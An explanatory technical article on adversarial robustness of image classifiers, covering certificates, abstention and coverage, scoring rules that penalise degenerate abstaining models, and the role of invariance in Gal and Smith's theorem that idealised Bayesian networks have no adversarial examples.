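# Invariance Assumptions in Proofs of Adversarial Robustness, and the Useless Models They Exclude

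## What do robustness, certification and invariance mean?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep its answer when its input changes slightly, even if someone chose the change to mislead the model. Research on it grew out of the discovery that image classifiers with high accuracy on ordinary photographs can fail on altered copies that people can't distinguish from the originals. Researchers have since developed attacks that find such copies, defences against the attacks, and mathematical proofs that no change below a certain size can alter a particular model's answer.

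Some of these proofs assume invariance, meaning that the model's output stays the same under changes that don't affect the correct answer, such as a shift of the whole picture. Gal and Smith (2018) proved the best-known theorem of this kind in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*. They assumed invariance because their argument would otherwise also cover models that resist attack only by hardly ever giving an answer.

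### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph stored as a list of pixel values, and returns a label. Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which apply a long series of simple arithmetic operations to the input. These operations use adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training on labelled examples. The network computes a probability for each possible label and predicts the most probable one. With only two labels, such as cat (0) and dog (1), it is enough to compute p, the probability of "dog".

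Gal and Smith use a threshold ε to define confident predictions. A prediction is confidently "dog" if p is above 1−ε and confidently "cat" if p is below ε. They suggest ε = 0.1, so a prediction of 0.95 is confident and one of 0.7 is not.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that a classifier gives a confident wrong answer. According to Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, Biggio and colleagues and, independently, Szegedy and colleagues discovered the weakness, and Szegedy's group gave it its name. The simplest attacks run the machinery of training in reverse. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is; an attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign method, which Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*,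 describe along with its stronger relatives, takes a single step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + r \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, and 𝓛 the loss. The attack changes every pixel by r, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss. Stronger attacks repeat this step many times with smaller changes.

Random noise rarely produces such changes. In one of Gal and Smith's experiments on images of handwritten digits, random noise of size 0.1 changed an ordinary network's label on 3% of the images, while an attack of the same size changed it on 52%. At size 0.2, the noise still changed the label on 3% of the images, and the attack changed it on 97%.

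Gal and Smith also count "garbage" images as adversarial examples. These images look nothing like the training data, but the model still labels them confidently. They need not resemble any original image.

### Surviving attacks and having a certificate

A claim of robustness needs a size. The perturbation radius r is the largest change to an input that the claim covers, and it means little until someone also names the distance. Altering all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 if distance means the largest change to any one pixel, and a change of 2.8 if it means ordinary straight-line distance. Given a distance d, Brau and colleagues define a classifier f as robust at an input x if

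$$d(x, x') \le r \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } x'.$$

(Many papers write ε for this radius, which has nothing to do with the confidence threshold.)

Developers cannot try every neighbour of an image, so they usually run the best attacks they know and count how often the model withstands them. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) calls this empirical robustness and notes that stronger attacks give stronger evidence. A failed attack can mean that no adversarial example exists nearby, or only that the search was poor. Adversarial training, the standard defence, has the same limit, because it trains the network on the most damaging perturbations an attack can find, and the attack may miss worse ones. Brau and colleagues describe how other empirical defences have repeatedly held against known attacks until a stronger or merely better-tuned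 attack weakened them.

A certificate is a proof that a model's prediction stays the same for every input in a stated region. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, notes that a certificate therefore excludes a whole family of attacks at once. This family includes attacks that nobody has invented yet.

One kind of certificate uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how far a network's label scores can move per unit of change in the input. If both changes are measured in straight-line distance, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most √2·L per unit. If the two highest scores are 2.4 for "cat" and 1.0 for "dog", and L is 1, the prediction cannot change within a radius of 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. If L is 10, the guaranteed radius is only about 0.1. Other methods also produce certificates. Randomized smoothing, for example, takes a vote over noisy copies of the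 input and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

Robustness and ease of certification are separate properties. Brau and colleagues point out that a network may be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it, while a simple linear classifier is easy to certify but may turn out to have tiny radii. They also stress that a certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the model mistakes a cat for a dog, the certificate guarantees "dog" for all the neighbouring images too. *Position* adds that the input might even be the product of an earlier attack, in which case the certificate guarantees the prediction that the attack produced.

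For this reason researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at radius r. If a model labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and 70 of those 90 have certificates at radius r, its certified accuracy is 70%.

### Transformations that leave the answer alone

A perturbation within radius r can be any change, provided that it is small. A transformation is a definite rule, such as "shift the picture one pixel to the right" or "rotate it by 90 degrees", and it can change the pixels enormously. For example, if a picture consists of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting it one pixel across the stripes turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, yet it is still a picture of the same stripes.

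Much of the theory deals with transformations that form a group. *Geometrically Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (Han, Rong and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard conditions. Applying two members of the group in a row must have the same effect as applying a single member. One member must do nothing, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. The operation must also be associative, so that the bracketing of a chain makes no difference. Rotations form a group. For example, rotating by 30 degrees and then by 40 is the same as rotating by 70, and rotating by −70 undoes it. Small distortions of an image do not form a group, because many small distortions in a row can add up to a large one. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) makes this point and warns that large distortions can change what a picture shows.

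The orbit of an input is the set of all inputs that the transformations can produce from it. *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment* (2025) gives the example of an insect, which is still the same insect when turned by 90 degrees. The orbit of its photograph under rotation contains that photograph at every angle. If the transformations form a group, each input belongs to exactly one orbit.

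A function f is invariant under a transformation g if f(g·x) = f(x), so transforming the input does not change the output. It is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x), so the output changes in a matching way. If a photograph of a cat is shifted ten pixels to the right, a classifier should still return "cat", which is invariance. A segmentation program, which marks the cat's pixels, should return the same outline ten pixels further right, which is equivariance.

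Molecules are a second example. Rotating a molecule does not change its energy, so a prediction of the energy should be invariant. But the forces on its atoms have directions, and Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) observe in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* that these rotate with the molecule. A prediction of the forces that stayed constant under rotation would be wrong, even if it looked stable.

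The task determines which transformations preserve the answer. Schuchardt and colleagues note that rotation may be harmless for an outline of cell nuclei but turns a handwritten 6 into a 9. *Geometric Deep Learning* contrasts tissue slides, which a technician can put under the microscope either way up, with road signs, whose mirror image can mean something else. A trained model does not necessarily have the same invariances as its task.

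### Abstention and coverage

Some models can abstain and return "don't know" instead of a label. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, describe the usual design, in which a classifier's predictions are scored for confidence and the model abstains when the score is below a threshold. In the two-class case with confidence threshold ε, any p from ε to 1−ε can count as "don't know", and Gal and Smith interpret low-confidence predictions this way.

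Coverage is the share of valid inputs on which the model gives a confident answer. Suppose a model is given 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs, answers confidently on 800 and gets 776 of those right. Its coverage is 80%, and its accuracy on the answered photographs is 97%. A stricter confidence threshold usually raises that accuracy but lowers coverage. Only valid inputs count, so a model loses no coverage by abstaining on a picture of random static.

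*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes two good reasons to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the correct label is itself unclear. In novelty rejection, the input lies in a region with little or no training data.

### Measuring what a model does not know

The theory of uncertainty has the same division. Aleatoric uncertainty is ambiguity in the data. For example, however many tosses of a fair coin a model has seen, its best prediction for the next toss is a 0.5 probability of heads. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data can reduce it.

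A lone network that outputs 0.5 gives no clue as to which of these is the cause. Several networks that all fit the training data can reveal it, because they agree about a coin and tend to disagree about an input unlike any they were trained on. To turn this into a number one needs entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a prediction in bits. For two labels it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

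which equals one bit at p = 0.5 and zero bits at p = 0 or p = 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then the mutual information between the model's weights ω and the label y of an input x, given the training data 𝓓:

$$I(\omega; y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = H\left[\text{average prediction}\right] - \text{average of } H\left[\text{each network's prediction}\right]$$

If two networks are equally likely, and one outputs 0 and the other 1, their average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of one bit. Each network's prediction is certain, so the average of their entropies is zero and the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If both networks output 0.5 instead, the average prediction still has an entropy of one bit, but so does each network's prediction, and the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

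Gal and Smith explain the quantity as the information one would gain about the weights by learning the label. If two networks output 0 and 1, the label shows which network is right. If both output 0.5, the label gives no information about the weights, just as tossing a coin already known to be fair gives no information about the coin.

Mutual information can be low when networks disagree but none of them is confident, a criticism reported in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026). For example, if the two networks output 0.3 and 0.7, they favour opposite labels, but the mutual information is only about 0.12 bits. The paper also calls the split between the two kinds of uncertainty a modelling convention. A coin toss is pure chance for a model with data only on the coin, but perhaps less so for one that has measurements of the throw.

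### Where the sampled networks come from

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. The designer chooses a prior distribution, and training updates it to a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data. The BNN's prediction is the average of the predictions from all settings of the weights, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability.

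A Gaussian process puts a probability distribution directly on functions instead of on weights. Its kernel is a formula for how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together, typically more strongly for nearby inputs than for distant ones. The plausible functions then agree near the training data and spread apart farther away, although with an unsuitable kernel the uncertainty may grow too slowly or not at all. Radford Neal showed that a BNN with one hidden layer and Gaussian priors on its weights becomes a Gaussian process as the layer grows infinitely wide.

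For a deep BNN, nobody can compute the average over all weights exactly, so researchers estimate it from samples. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats a setting of the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape where more probable settings lie lower. It gives the ball random pushes and records its position at intervals, and in the long run the recorded positions follow the posterior. Feng and colleagues call HMC the "gold standard" for BNNs but put its practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights, far too few for a large modern network. Larger networks need approximations that take less computation, and Gillis and Trappenberg warn that these often differ substantially from HMC's results.

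### The puzzle

A model could store its training examples, return the right label when it sees one of them unchanged, and abstain on everything else. If an attacker alters even one pixel, the model answers "don't know". No attack can make it give a confident wrong answer, because it gives no confident answers outside the training set. Gal and Smith call such models "trivially" robust. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, had already noted that a classifier trivially achieves zero error by rejecting every input. Abstention can also distort experiments, so *Robust Privacy* (2026) made its models always return a label in some attack tests. Otherwise, an attack might have failed only because the model refused to answer. A model that abstains on every new input defeats every attack but is useless, so a definition of robustness also needs a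 condition that ensures confident, correct answers on valid inputs the model has never seen.

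## Which models are robust but useless, and can scoring rules exclude them?

Several degenerate models meet a definition of robustness but are useless, such as a lookup table that abstains on every new input. Which of them pass depends on the definition. Under stability, the output must be the same for every input within radius r. Safe fallback is weaker because it also allows the output to change to "don't know", so a model fails only if it confidently switches to another label. Gal and Smith's definition combines safe fallback with a ban on confident labels for garbage images.

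### One answer for everything

A constant classifier returns "cat" for every input, so it is stable at every radius. Only constant classifiers are stable at every possible input. If a photograph that a model labels "cat" fades gradually into one that it labels "dog", the label switches somewhere along the way, and the inputs just before and after the switch lie within r of each other, however small the radius r is. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves this for real-valued inputs. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) has the equivalent result that a classifier on a box of real-valued inputs is continuous only if it is constant. Researchers therefore require stability only around inputs drawn from the data, or let the model flag inputs where it cannot guarantee stability.

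Even around real data, a large radius favours the constant classifier. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) compares two ways to score a model's answer on a perturbed input. "Constant-in-the-ball" scoring checks the answer against the true label of the original input, and "exact-in-the-ball" scoring checks it against the true label of the perturbed input. If the attacker may move an input anywhere, a constant function has the best constant-in-the-ball score, because if a model gives two different answers, the attacker can move any input to a point where it gives the wrong one. Under exact-in-the-ball scoring, the best function is the true labelling. But nobody has true labels for every possible perturbed photograph, so image benchmarks use the original label and keep the radius small.

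The constant classifier has low certified accuracy when the test classes are balanced. With ten equally common classes, it is right on 10% of the images and has a certificate for all of them, so its certified accuracy is 10% at every radius. But if 95% of the test images were cats, a classifier that always predicted "cat" would have 95% certified accuracy.

*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) shows that a system can also lower its measured error by reporting broader categories. For example, a model that answers "animal" for both cats and dogs is marked correct on both if the test accepts that answer.

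### Answers only at or near the training data

A model that always abstains is stable, has safe fallback and never labels garbage. It also meets any limit on the share of inputs that get a wrong answer. Li writes this share as the rate of answering times the error rate among the answers, so a model that answers 4% of the time and is always wrong meets a limit of 5%. In one of Li's training runs, a classifier for network intrusion alerts met its error target without deciding any alerts, although this did not recur when Li retrained it.

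The lookup table has safe fallback but is not stable at its training images. A nearest-neighbour classifier with a distance cut-off labels slightly more inputs. It gives an input the label of the closest training image if that image lies within a distance τ, and abstains otherwise.

This cut-off yields a robustness certificate. Let D be the smallest distance between two training images with different labels. If the model confidently labels x a cat and x′ a dog, then x lies within τ of a stored cat and x′ within τ of a stored dog. The two stored images are at least D apart, so x and x′ are at least D − 2τ apart, and no smaller perturbation can change one confident label into the other. With D = 6 and τ = 2, the guaranteed radius is 2. With τ = 0.5 it is 5, but the model confidently labels far fewer inputs. As τ shrinks to zero, the radius approaches D and the model becomes the lookup table.

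Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network condensed each image into 512 numbers, called features. They applied the cut-off to these features and let the attacker move them any distance along a random line. With features learned without labels, tightening the cut-off from 3.0 to 2.0 lowered the error under attack from 40.7% to 26.2% but raised abstention on unaltered images from 2.2% to 28.7%. With features learned from labels, the same change lowered the error from 60.5% to 33.4%, and abstention stayed at 0.0%. Training with labels pulls images of the same class together, so a tighter cut-off excludes fewer of them.

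The lookup table and the cut-off both make the output jump, which suggests excluding them by requiring a continuous output. But a Gaussian process with a very short length scale is continuous and almost as useless. A common kernel for inputs at distance d is

$$k = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where the length scale ℓ sets how far the influence of a training example reaches. Before training, the variance of the function's value is 1 everywhere. One noise-free training example reduces the variance at distance d to

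$$1 - k^2 = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{\ell^2}\right).$$

This is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at d = ℓ and 0.98 at d = 2ℓ, where the example has almost no effect. The example's effect on the average prediction also shrinks as d grows. If the example has the value 1 and the average before training was 0, the average after training is 0.61 at d = ℓ and 0.14 at d = 2ℓ.

Changing every pixel of a 28-by-28 training image by 0.01 moves it a straight-line distance of 0.28. If ℓ is 0.1, the variance at the altered image is 0.9996, although a person could not tell the two images apart. Gal and Smith require uncertainty to rise fast enough away from the training data but set no limit on how fast it may rise.

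| Model | Stability within r | Safe fallback within r | No confident labels on garbage | Coverage of new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant classifier | Yes, for every r | Yes, for every r | No | 100% |
| Always abstains | Yes, for every r | Yes, for every r | Yes | 0% |
| Lookup table | No, at its training images | Yes, if r is below D | Yes | About 0% |
| Nearest neighbour, small τ | No, at the edge of each accepted region | Yes, if r is below D − 2τ | Yes | Low |
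| Gaussian process, very short ℓ | No, at the edge of each confident region | Yes, if r is well below D | Yes | Low |

### Putting a price on abstention

Certified accuracy penalises all five models if abstentions count as errors. A model that abstains on every new image would then score 0%. This matters for randomized smoothing, which abstains when the vote over noisy copies is too close to support a certificate. *Robust Privacy* reports these abstentions because leaving them out would overstate the guarantee.

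If abstaining is penalized as much as a wrong answer, however, it never improves a model's score. An older approach, which *Answer or Abstain* (2026) traces to work by Chow in 1957, gives abstention its own penalty c, between 0 and 0.5. The penalty is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. If the most probable label has probability p, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the best policy is to abstain when p is below 1 − c. *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) calls this Chow's decision rule. Gal and Smith's confidence threshold has the same form, and their suggested ε = 0.1 suits a user for whom a wrong answer is ten times as bad as no answer.

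*ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) extended this rejection penalty to attacks by scoring each image by the highest loss that any perturbation within r can cause. It points out that a model can reject everything at c = 0, and a two-class model has no incentive to reject anything at c = 0.5 or more. Intermediate penalties do not reliably exclude useless models either. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) reports that even the best adversarially trained classifiers struggled to exceed 67% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Such a classifier has an average loss of about 0.33 per image. If c is 0.2, a model that always abstains has a loss of only 0.2 and gets the better score.

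A remedy is to treat unaltered and altered inputs differently, as Tramèr (2021) does in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Write ⊥ for "don't know", and call a classifier that can return it a detector. A detector f fails on an image x with label y if

$$f(x) \neq y \quad \text{or} \quad f(x') \notin \{y, \bot\} \text{ for some } x' \text{ within } r \text{ of } x.$$

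The robust error with rejection is the share of images on which the detector fails. Abstaining counts as an error only when the image is unaltered. The always-abstaining model and the lookup table therefore fail on every new image, and the constant classifier fails on 90% of the images in a balanced ten-class test.

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, report error on unaltered inputs and error under attack separately, and prove that there is a tradeoff between them. If a two-class model keeps its decision boundary but starts to abstain on an additional region, the unaltered inputs there that it used to label correctly now count as errors, and the altered inputs there that it used to mislabel no longer do. The error on unaltered inputs therefore rises and the error under attack falls, whichever region the designer picks. The tradeoff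 can still be worthwhile. *Playing it Safe* (2019) made an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier abstain close to its decision boundary, and a narrow band lowered the error under attack by more than it raised the error on unaltered images.

### When tiny changes silence a model

If a scoring rule doesn't penalize abstaining on altered images, a model can score well even though an attacker can make it abstain with a change too small to see. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and then needs a human to take over. They found this weakness in CCAT, a training method that makes networks less confident on adversarial inputs. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, a model trained with CCAT abstained on only 1.82% of unaltered images, and its robust accuracy with rejection was 75.50% under changes of up to 0.4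 per pixel. But for 99.30% of the test images, they found a change of at most 0.02 per pixel that made the model abstain.

They therefore let the price of abstention depend on the size s of the perturbation. The step loss charges the full price of 1 for abstaining on small perturbations and nothing for larger ones. The ramp loss declines gradually:

$$\ell_{\text{step}}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \le a\,r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{ramp}}(s) = \left(1 - \frac{s}{r}\right)^t$$

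Here a is between 0 and 1, and a larger t makes the ramp fall faster. For each image, the attacker chooses the perturbation within r that causes the highest loss. A wrong label has a loss of 1, and an abstention has the loss set for that perturbation size. The total robust loss is the average of these highest losses over all images. At a = 0 the step loss reproduces Tramèr's score, and at a = 1 every abstention within r counts as an error.

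Chen and colleagues also proposed a defence, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). It takes an ordinary classifier, attacks each input within a small radius, and abstains if the label changes. Suppose every image lies at least ¾r from the decision boundary on the correct side, and CPR abstains within ¼r of the boundary. An image perturbed by up to ½r then still gets the correct label. A larger perturbation, up to r, may cause CPR to abstain but can't produce a wrong label, because crossing the abstention band takes a change of more than r. The step loss is therefore zero for any a up to ½. Without abstention, the same classifier fails on every image that lies less than r from the boundary.

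The table gives total robust losses under the step loss, with r = 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, is combined with either a simple confidence threshold or CPR.

| Method | MNIST, a = 0 | MNIST, a = 0.05 | MNIST, a = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, a = 0 | CIFAR-10, a = 0.05 | CIFAR-10, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 0.168 | 0.926 | 1.000 | 0.723 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
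| TRADES with threshold | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| TRADES with CPR | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.429 |

CCAT's loss on MNIST rises from 0.168 to 0.926 once the scoring rule penalizes abstaining on perturbations of up to 0.015, while the other two methods' losses hardly change. CPR does not have the lowest loss under every penalty. With a ramp loss of t = 2, which penalizes abstaining on larger perturbations more heavily, its loss on MNIST was 0.130, against 0.075 for the simple threshold. All these figures come from a collection of strong attacks rather than certificates, so the true losses may be higher.

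Accuracy under attack can also mislead when a model is allowed to abstain. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested many adversarial training methods in this setting. Several improved accuracy under attack but made the model's uncertainty a poorer guide to its mistakes, so abstaining on the most uncertain inputs removed fewer errors. The researchers aimed to minimise the error rate among answered inputs under attack while keeping coverage under attack above a fixed floor, which rules out a model that always abstains.

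### A robust detector contains a robust classifier

Tramèr proved that detecting altered images, which looks much easier than labelling them correctly, has an advantage of at most a factor of two in the radius if computing time is unlimited. Any detector can be turned into a classifier that never abstains and whose robust error at radius r/2 is no higher than the detector's robust error with rejection at radius r.

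Given an input x̂, the new classifier runs the detector. If the detector returns a label, the classifier returns the same label. If the detector abstains, the classifier searches all inputs within r/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that input. If there is none, it guesses.

To see why this works, suppose the detector does not fail on an image x with label y. It then labels x correctly and answers either y or "don't know" on every input within r of x. An attacker now moves x to some x̂ at most r/2 away.

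1. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is y, because x̂ lies within r of x.
2. If it abstains on x̂, the search cannot come up empty, because x itself lies within r/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it.
3. The search may find some other accepted input x′ first. But x′ is at most r/2 from x̂, which is at most r/2 from x, so by the triangle inequality x′ lies within r of x. Its label must also be y.

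The classifier is therefore right on every such x̂ and can fail only on images where the detector fails. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

This construction doesn't help a lookup table classify new images. The table abstains on the unaltered x, so the guarantee in the second step doesn't hold. Unless a training image lies within r/2, the search finds nothing and the classifier guesses, which gives 10% accuracy with ten classes. Around the training images the construction works, and it turns the lookup table into a nearest-neighbour classifier with cut-off r/2.

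For a neural network the search is far too slow to use, so Tramèr treats the theorem as a plausibility check. He examined 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One detector claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 within a straight-line distance of 2.9. This implies a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy within 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Stronger attacks later broke a number of these detectors. The check alone can't refute a claim, because slow classifiers might be better than fast ones. Tramèr argues that this is unlikely because the amount of data seems to limit robustness more than computing power does, and his construction needs no extra data.

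Conversely, a classifier that is robust at r/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at r, by abstaining whenever some input within r/2 gets a different label. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, adapted this construction to a model that sees all the unlabelled test inputs, altered or not, before it answers. They reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, against 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier. But Tramèr cites a classifier with about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255, which already implies a slow detector with about 79% at 8/255. Palumbo and colleagues therefore mainly improved speed, although their model also withstood attacks designed for its setting.

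The factor of two applies only when a distance limits the attacker. Balcan and colleagues let the attacker change features by any amount in a random direction, which makes abstention necessary. They prove that if a classifier must always answer, the attacker succeeds against at least one class with a probability of nearly one half or more. This is because the classifier has to divide the whole feature space among its labels, so at least one label gets no more than half of it.

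### Usefulness without a test set

The scoring rules apply to one trained model and one sample of inputs, but statistics can extend the result to other inputs from the same source. Li combines a limit on wrong answers with a minimum rate of answering. If at most 5% of all inputs get a wrong answer and at least 50% get some answer, then at least 45% get a correct one, and at most 10% of the answers are wrong. Li confirms the minimum rate with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a rate in a sample is likely to be from the true rate. But all this requires an existing model. A score also depends on keeping the test images out of training, since a lookup table that contains them has perfect coverage of the test.

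A proof that a whole class of models is both robust and useful can't rely on test results, so the usefulness has to follow from the assumptions. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, Balcan and colleagues assume that small balls of radius τ/2 cover nearly all of each class, and that each ball has enough probability to receive a training example. The model then abstains on only a small share of natural inputs. Palumbo and colleagues instead assume that a perfectly robust classifier exists at two thirds of the attacker's radius. This lets them bound the error in advance from the number of examples and the flexibility of the class of models. The bound applies only if their search finds a suitable model, which it may not.

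The assumption about balls becomes hard to satisfy when images vary in many ways. If a class varies in ten independent ways and the cut-off is fine enough to divide each into ten steps, there are ten billion combinations to cover. Gal and Smith's theorem uses invariance to let one training image stand for its entire orbit, so the training set doesn't need to include every combination.

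## How does the invariance assumption enter the no-adversarial-examples theorem?

Gal and Smith prove that an "idealised" Bayesian neural network has no adversarial examples. Their theorem covers two-class models whose output p, the probability of "dog", changes continuously with the input. An idealised network must meet two conditions. The invariance condition requires the network to classify correctly every training image and every label-preserving transformation of one. The uncertainty condition requires it to make no confident predictions away from those images. The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from these definitions.

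### The enlarged training set

Under Gal and Smith's definition, an input is an adversarial example in either of two cases:

1. It lies far from the training data, and the model still labels it confidently.
2. It is a small perturbation of an input that the model labels confidently, and the model confidently gives it the other label.

A switch to "don't know" falls under neither case. With the confidence threshold at ε = 0.1, an attack that moves p from 0.97 to 0.6 fails, while one that moves it to 0.04 succeeds.

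The theorem assumes that the data contain no ambiguity. If the same photograph were labelled once as a cat and once as a dog in the training set, no network could output both p = 0 and p = 1 for it. Gal and Smith say that a version of the proof based on mutual information instead of entropy could allow for noisy labels.

They then define 𝒯 as the set of all transformations T that leave the true label alone:

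$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid T(x)) \quad \text{for every training input } x \text{ and both labels } y.$$

Here p(y | x) is the true probability of label y for the input x, not the model's output. For photographs, 𝒯 might contain shifts and small local distortions, and it need not be a group. The proof takes 𝒯 as given. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, object that it is unclear how anyone could check a network against all the symmetries of its data.

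Next, the proof replaces the training set X with an enlarged one:

$$X^{+} = \{\, T(x) : x \in X,\; T \in \mathcal{T} \,\}$$

Each T(x) has the same label as x. Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs in pictures taken from directly above, where rotating the picture never changes the answer. With 100 training photographs, X⁺ contains 36,000 images if rotations are by whole degrees, and infinitely many if any angle is allowed. The network doesn't have to be trained on all these images, because X⁺ is used only in the proof. A network with built-in rotation invariance that classifies a photograph correctly also classifies every rotated copy correctly.

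### Exact answers and confident balls

An idealised network outputs exactly 1 on every dog in X⁺ and exactly 0 on every cat. Invariance enters the theorem through this definition, because a network that is right on both x and T(x) must give them the same output. The network is therefore invariant on the orbits of the training images, but the definition doesn't restrict how its output changes under T on other images.

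The Bayesian version averages the predictions of many idealised networks. Since they all output 1 on the dogs in X⁺ and 0 on the cats, their average does too.

Real networks can only approximate this. They usually turn a score s into a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them. A score of 5, for example, gives 0.993. The difference matters little here, because the next step works for any model that is correct with high confidence on X⁺.

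That step is a lemma. For each x in X⁺ there is a radius δₓ > 0 such that the model confidently gives the label of x to every input in the ball

$$B(x, \delta_x) = \{\, x' : \lVert x' - x \rVert < \delta_x \,\},$$

where the bars stand for straight-line distance. To prove it, take a dog x, so that p(x) = 1. Continuity means that for any tolerance there is a distance within which p changes by less than that tolerance. Choose ε as the tolerance and call the distance δₓ. Then p stays above 1 − ε throughout the ball. For a cat, p starts at 0 and stays below ε by the same argument.

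A toy model with a single number as its input shows what the balls look like. Put one training cat at 0 and one training dog at 1, and let

$$p(x) = \begin{cases} \min(|x|,\ 0.5) & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \\ \max(1 - |x - 1|,\ 0.5) & \text{if } x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The output is 0 at the cat, 1 at the dog, and 0.5 at every point at least half a unit away from both. With ε = 0.1, the model confidently answers "cat" between −0.1 and 0.1 and "dog" between 0.9 and 1.1, so each ball has radius 0.1.

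### Uncertainty outside the balls completes the proof

Write U for the union of all the balls. The uncertainty condition is that the epistemic uncertainty exceeds H(ε) everywhere outside U:

$$I(\omega; y \mid x', \mathcal{D}) > H(\varepsilon) \quad \text{for every } x' \notin U.$$

For ε = 0.1, H(ε) is about 0.47 bits. The proof then splits into two cases, depending on whether an arbitrary input x′ lies in one of the balls.

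1. Suppose x′ lies outside every ball. Mutual information equals the entropy of the average prediction minus a quantity that is never negative, so H(p(x′)) ≥ I > H(ε). Entropy rises as p goes from 0 to 0.5 and falls symmetrically from 0.5 to 1. It can therefore exceed H(ε) only if p(x′) is between ε and 1 − ε. The model is not confident at x′, so x′ is not an adversarial example.
2. Suppose x′ lies in a ball around some x in X⁺. By the lemma, the model confidently gives x′ the label of x. Gal and Smith conclude that the model classifies x′ correctly, so x′ is not an adversarial example either.

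This covers every possible input, which proves the theorem.

For garbage images, the uncertainty condition is almost the same as the conclusion. In the proof, "far from the training data" in effect means outside the balls, where the condition directly forbids confident answers. If one of the balls is large enough to contain a picture of random static, the theorem does not rule out a confident label for that picture.

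The argument for small perturbations is incomplete. Step 2 compares x′ with the centre of its ball, but the definition compares it with the image the attacker started from. An attack could start near the edge of a cat's ball and end just inside a dog's. Suppose the toy model's output stayed at 0 until 0.495 and then climbed to 1 at 0.505, with equally steep changes to 0.5 on the outer sides. The balls would then have a radius of 0.496, and moving the input from 0.4955 to 0.5045 would turn a confident "cat" into a confident "dog". Both inputs pass step 2, although they differ by only 0.009. The theorem therefore holds only if "small" means smaller than the distance between the confident cats and the confident dogs, and the proof doesn't establish that distance.

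An attacker who starts at the centre of a ball must first leave it, which takes a change of at least δₓ. This is one reason the number of valid inputs in X⁺ matters.

### What happens without invariance

Gal and Smith call coverage full if every valid input is a transformed copy of some training input. All valid inputs then belong to X⁺, where the network is exactly right, so the model answers them confidently. An attacker who starts from a valid picture also starts at the centre of a ball. Full coverage also justifies the word "correctly" in step 2 for valid inputs. Without full coverage, a valid dog picture missing from X⁺ might lie in the ball around a cat picture, where the model would confidently call it a cat.

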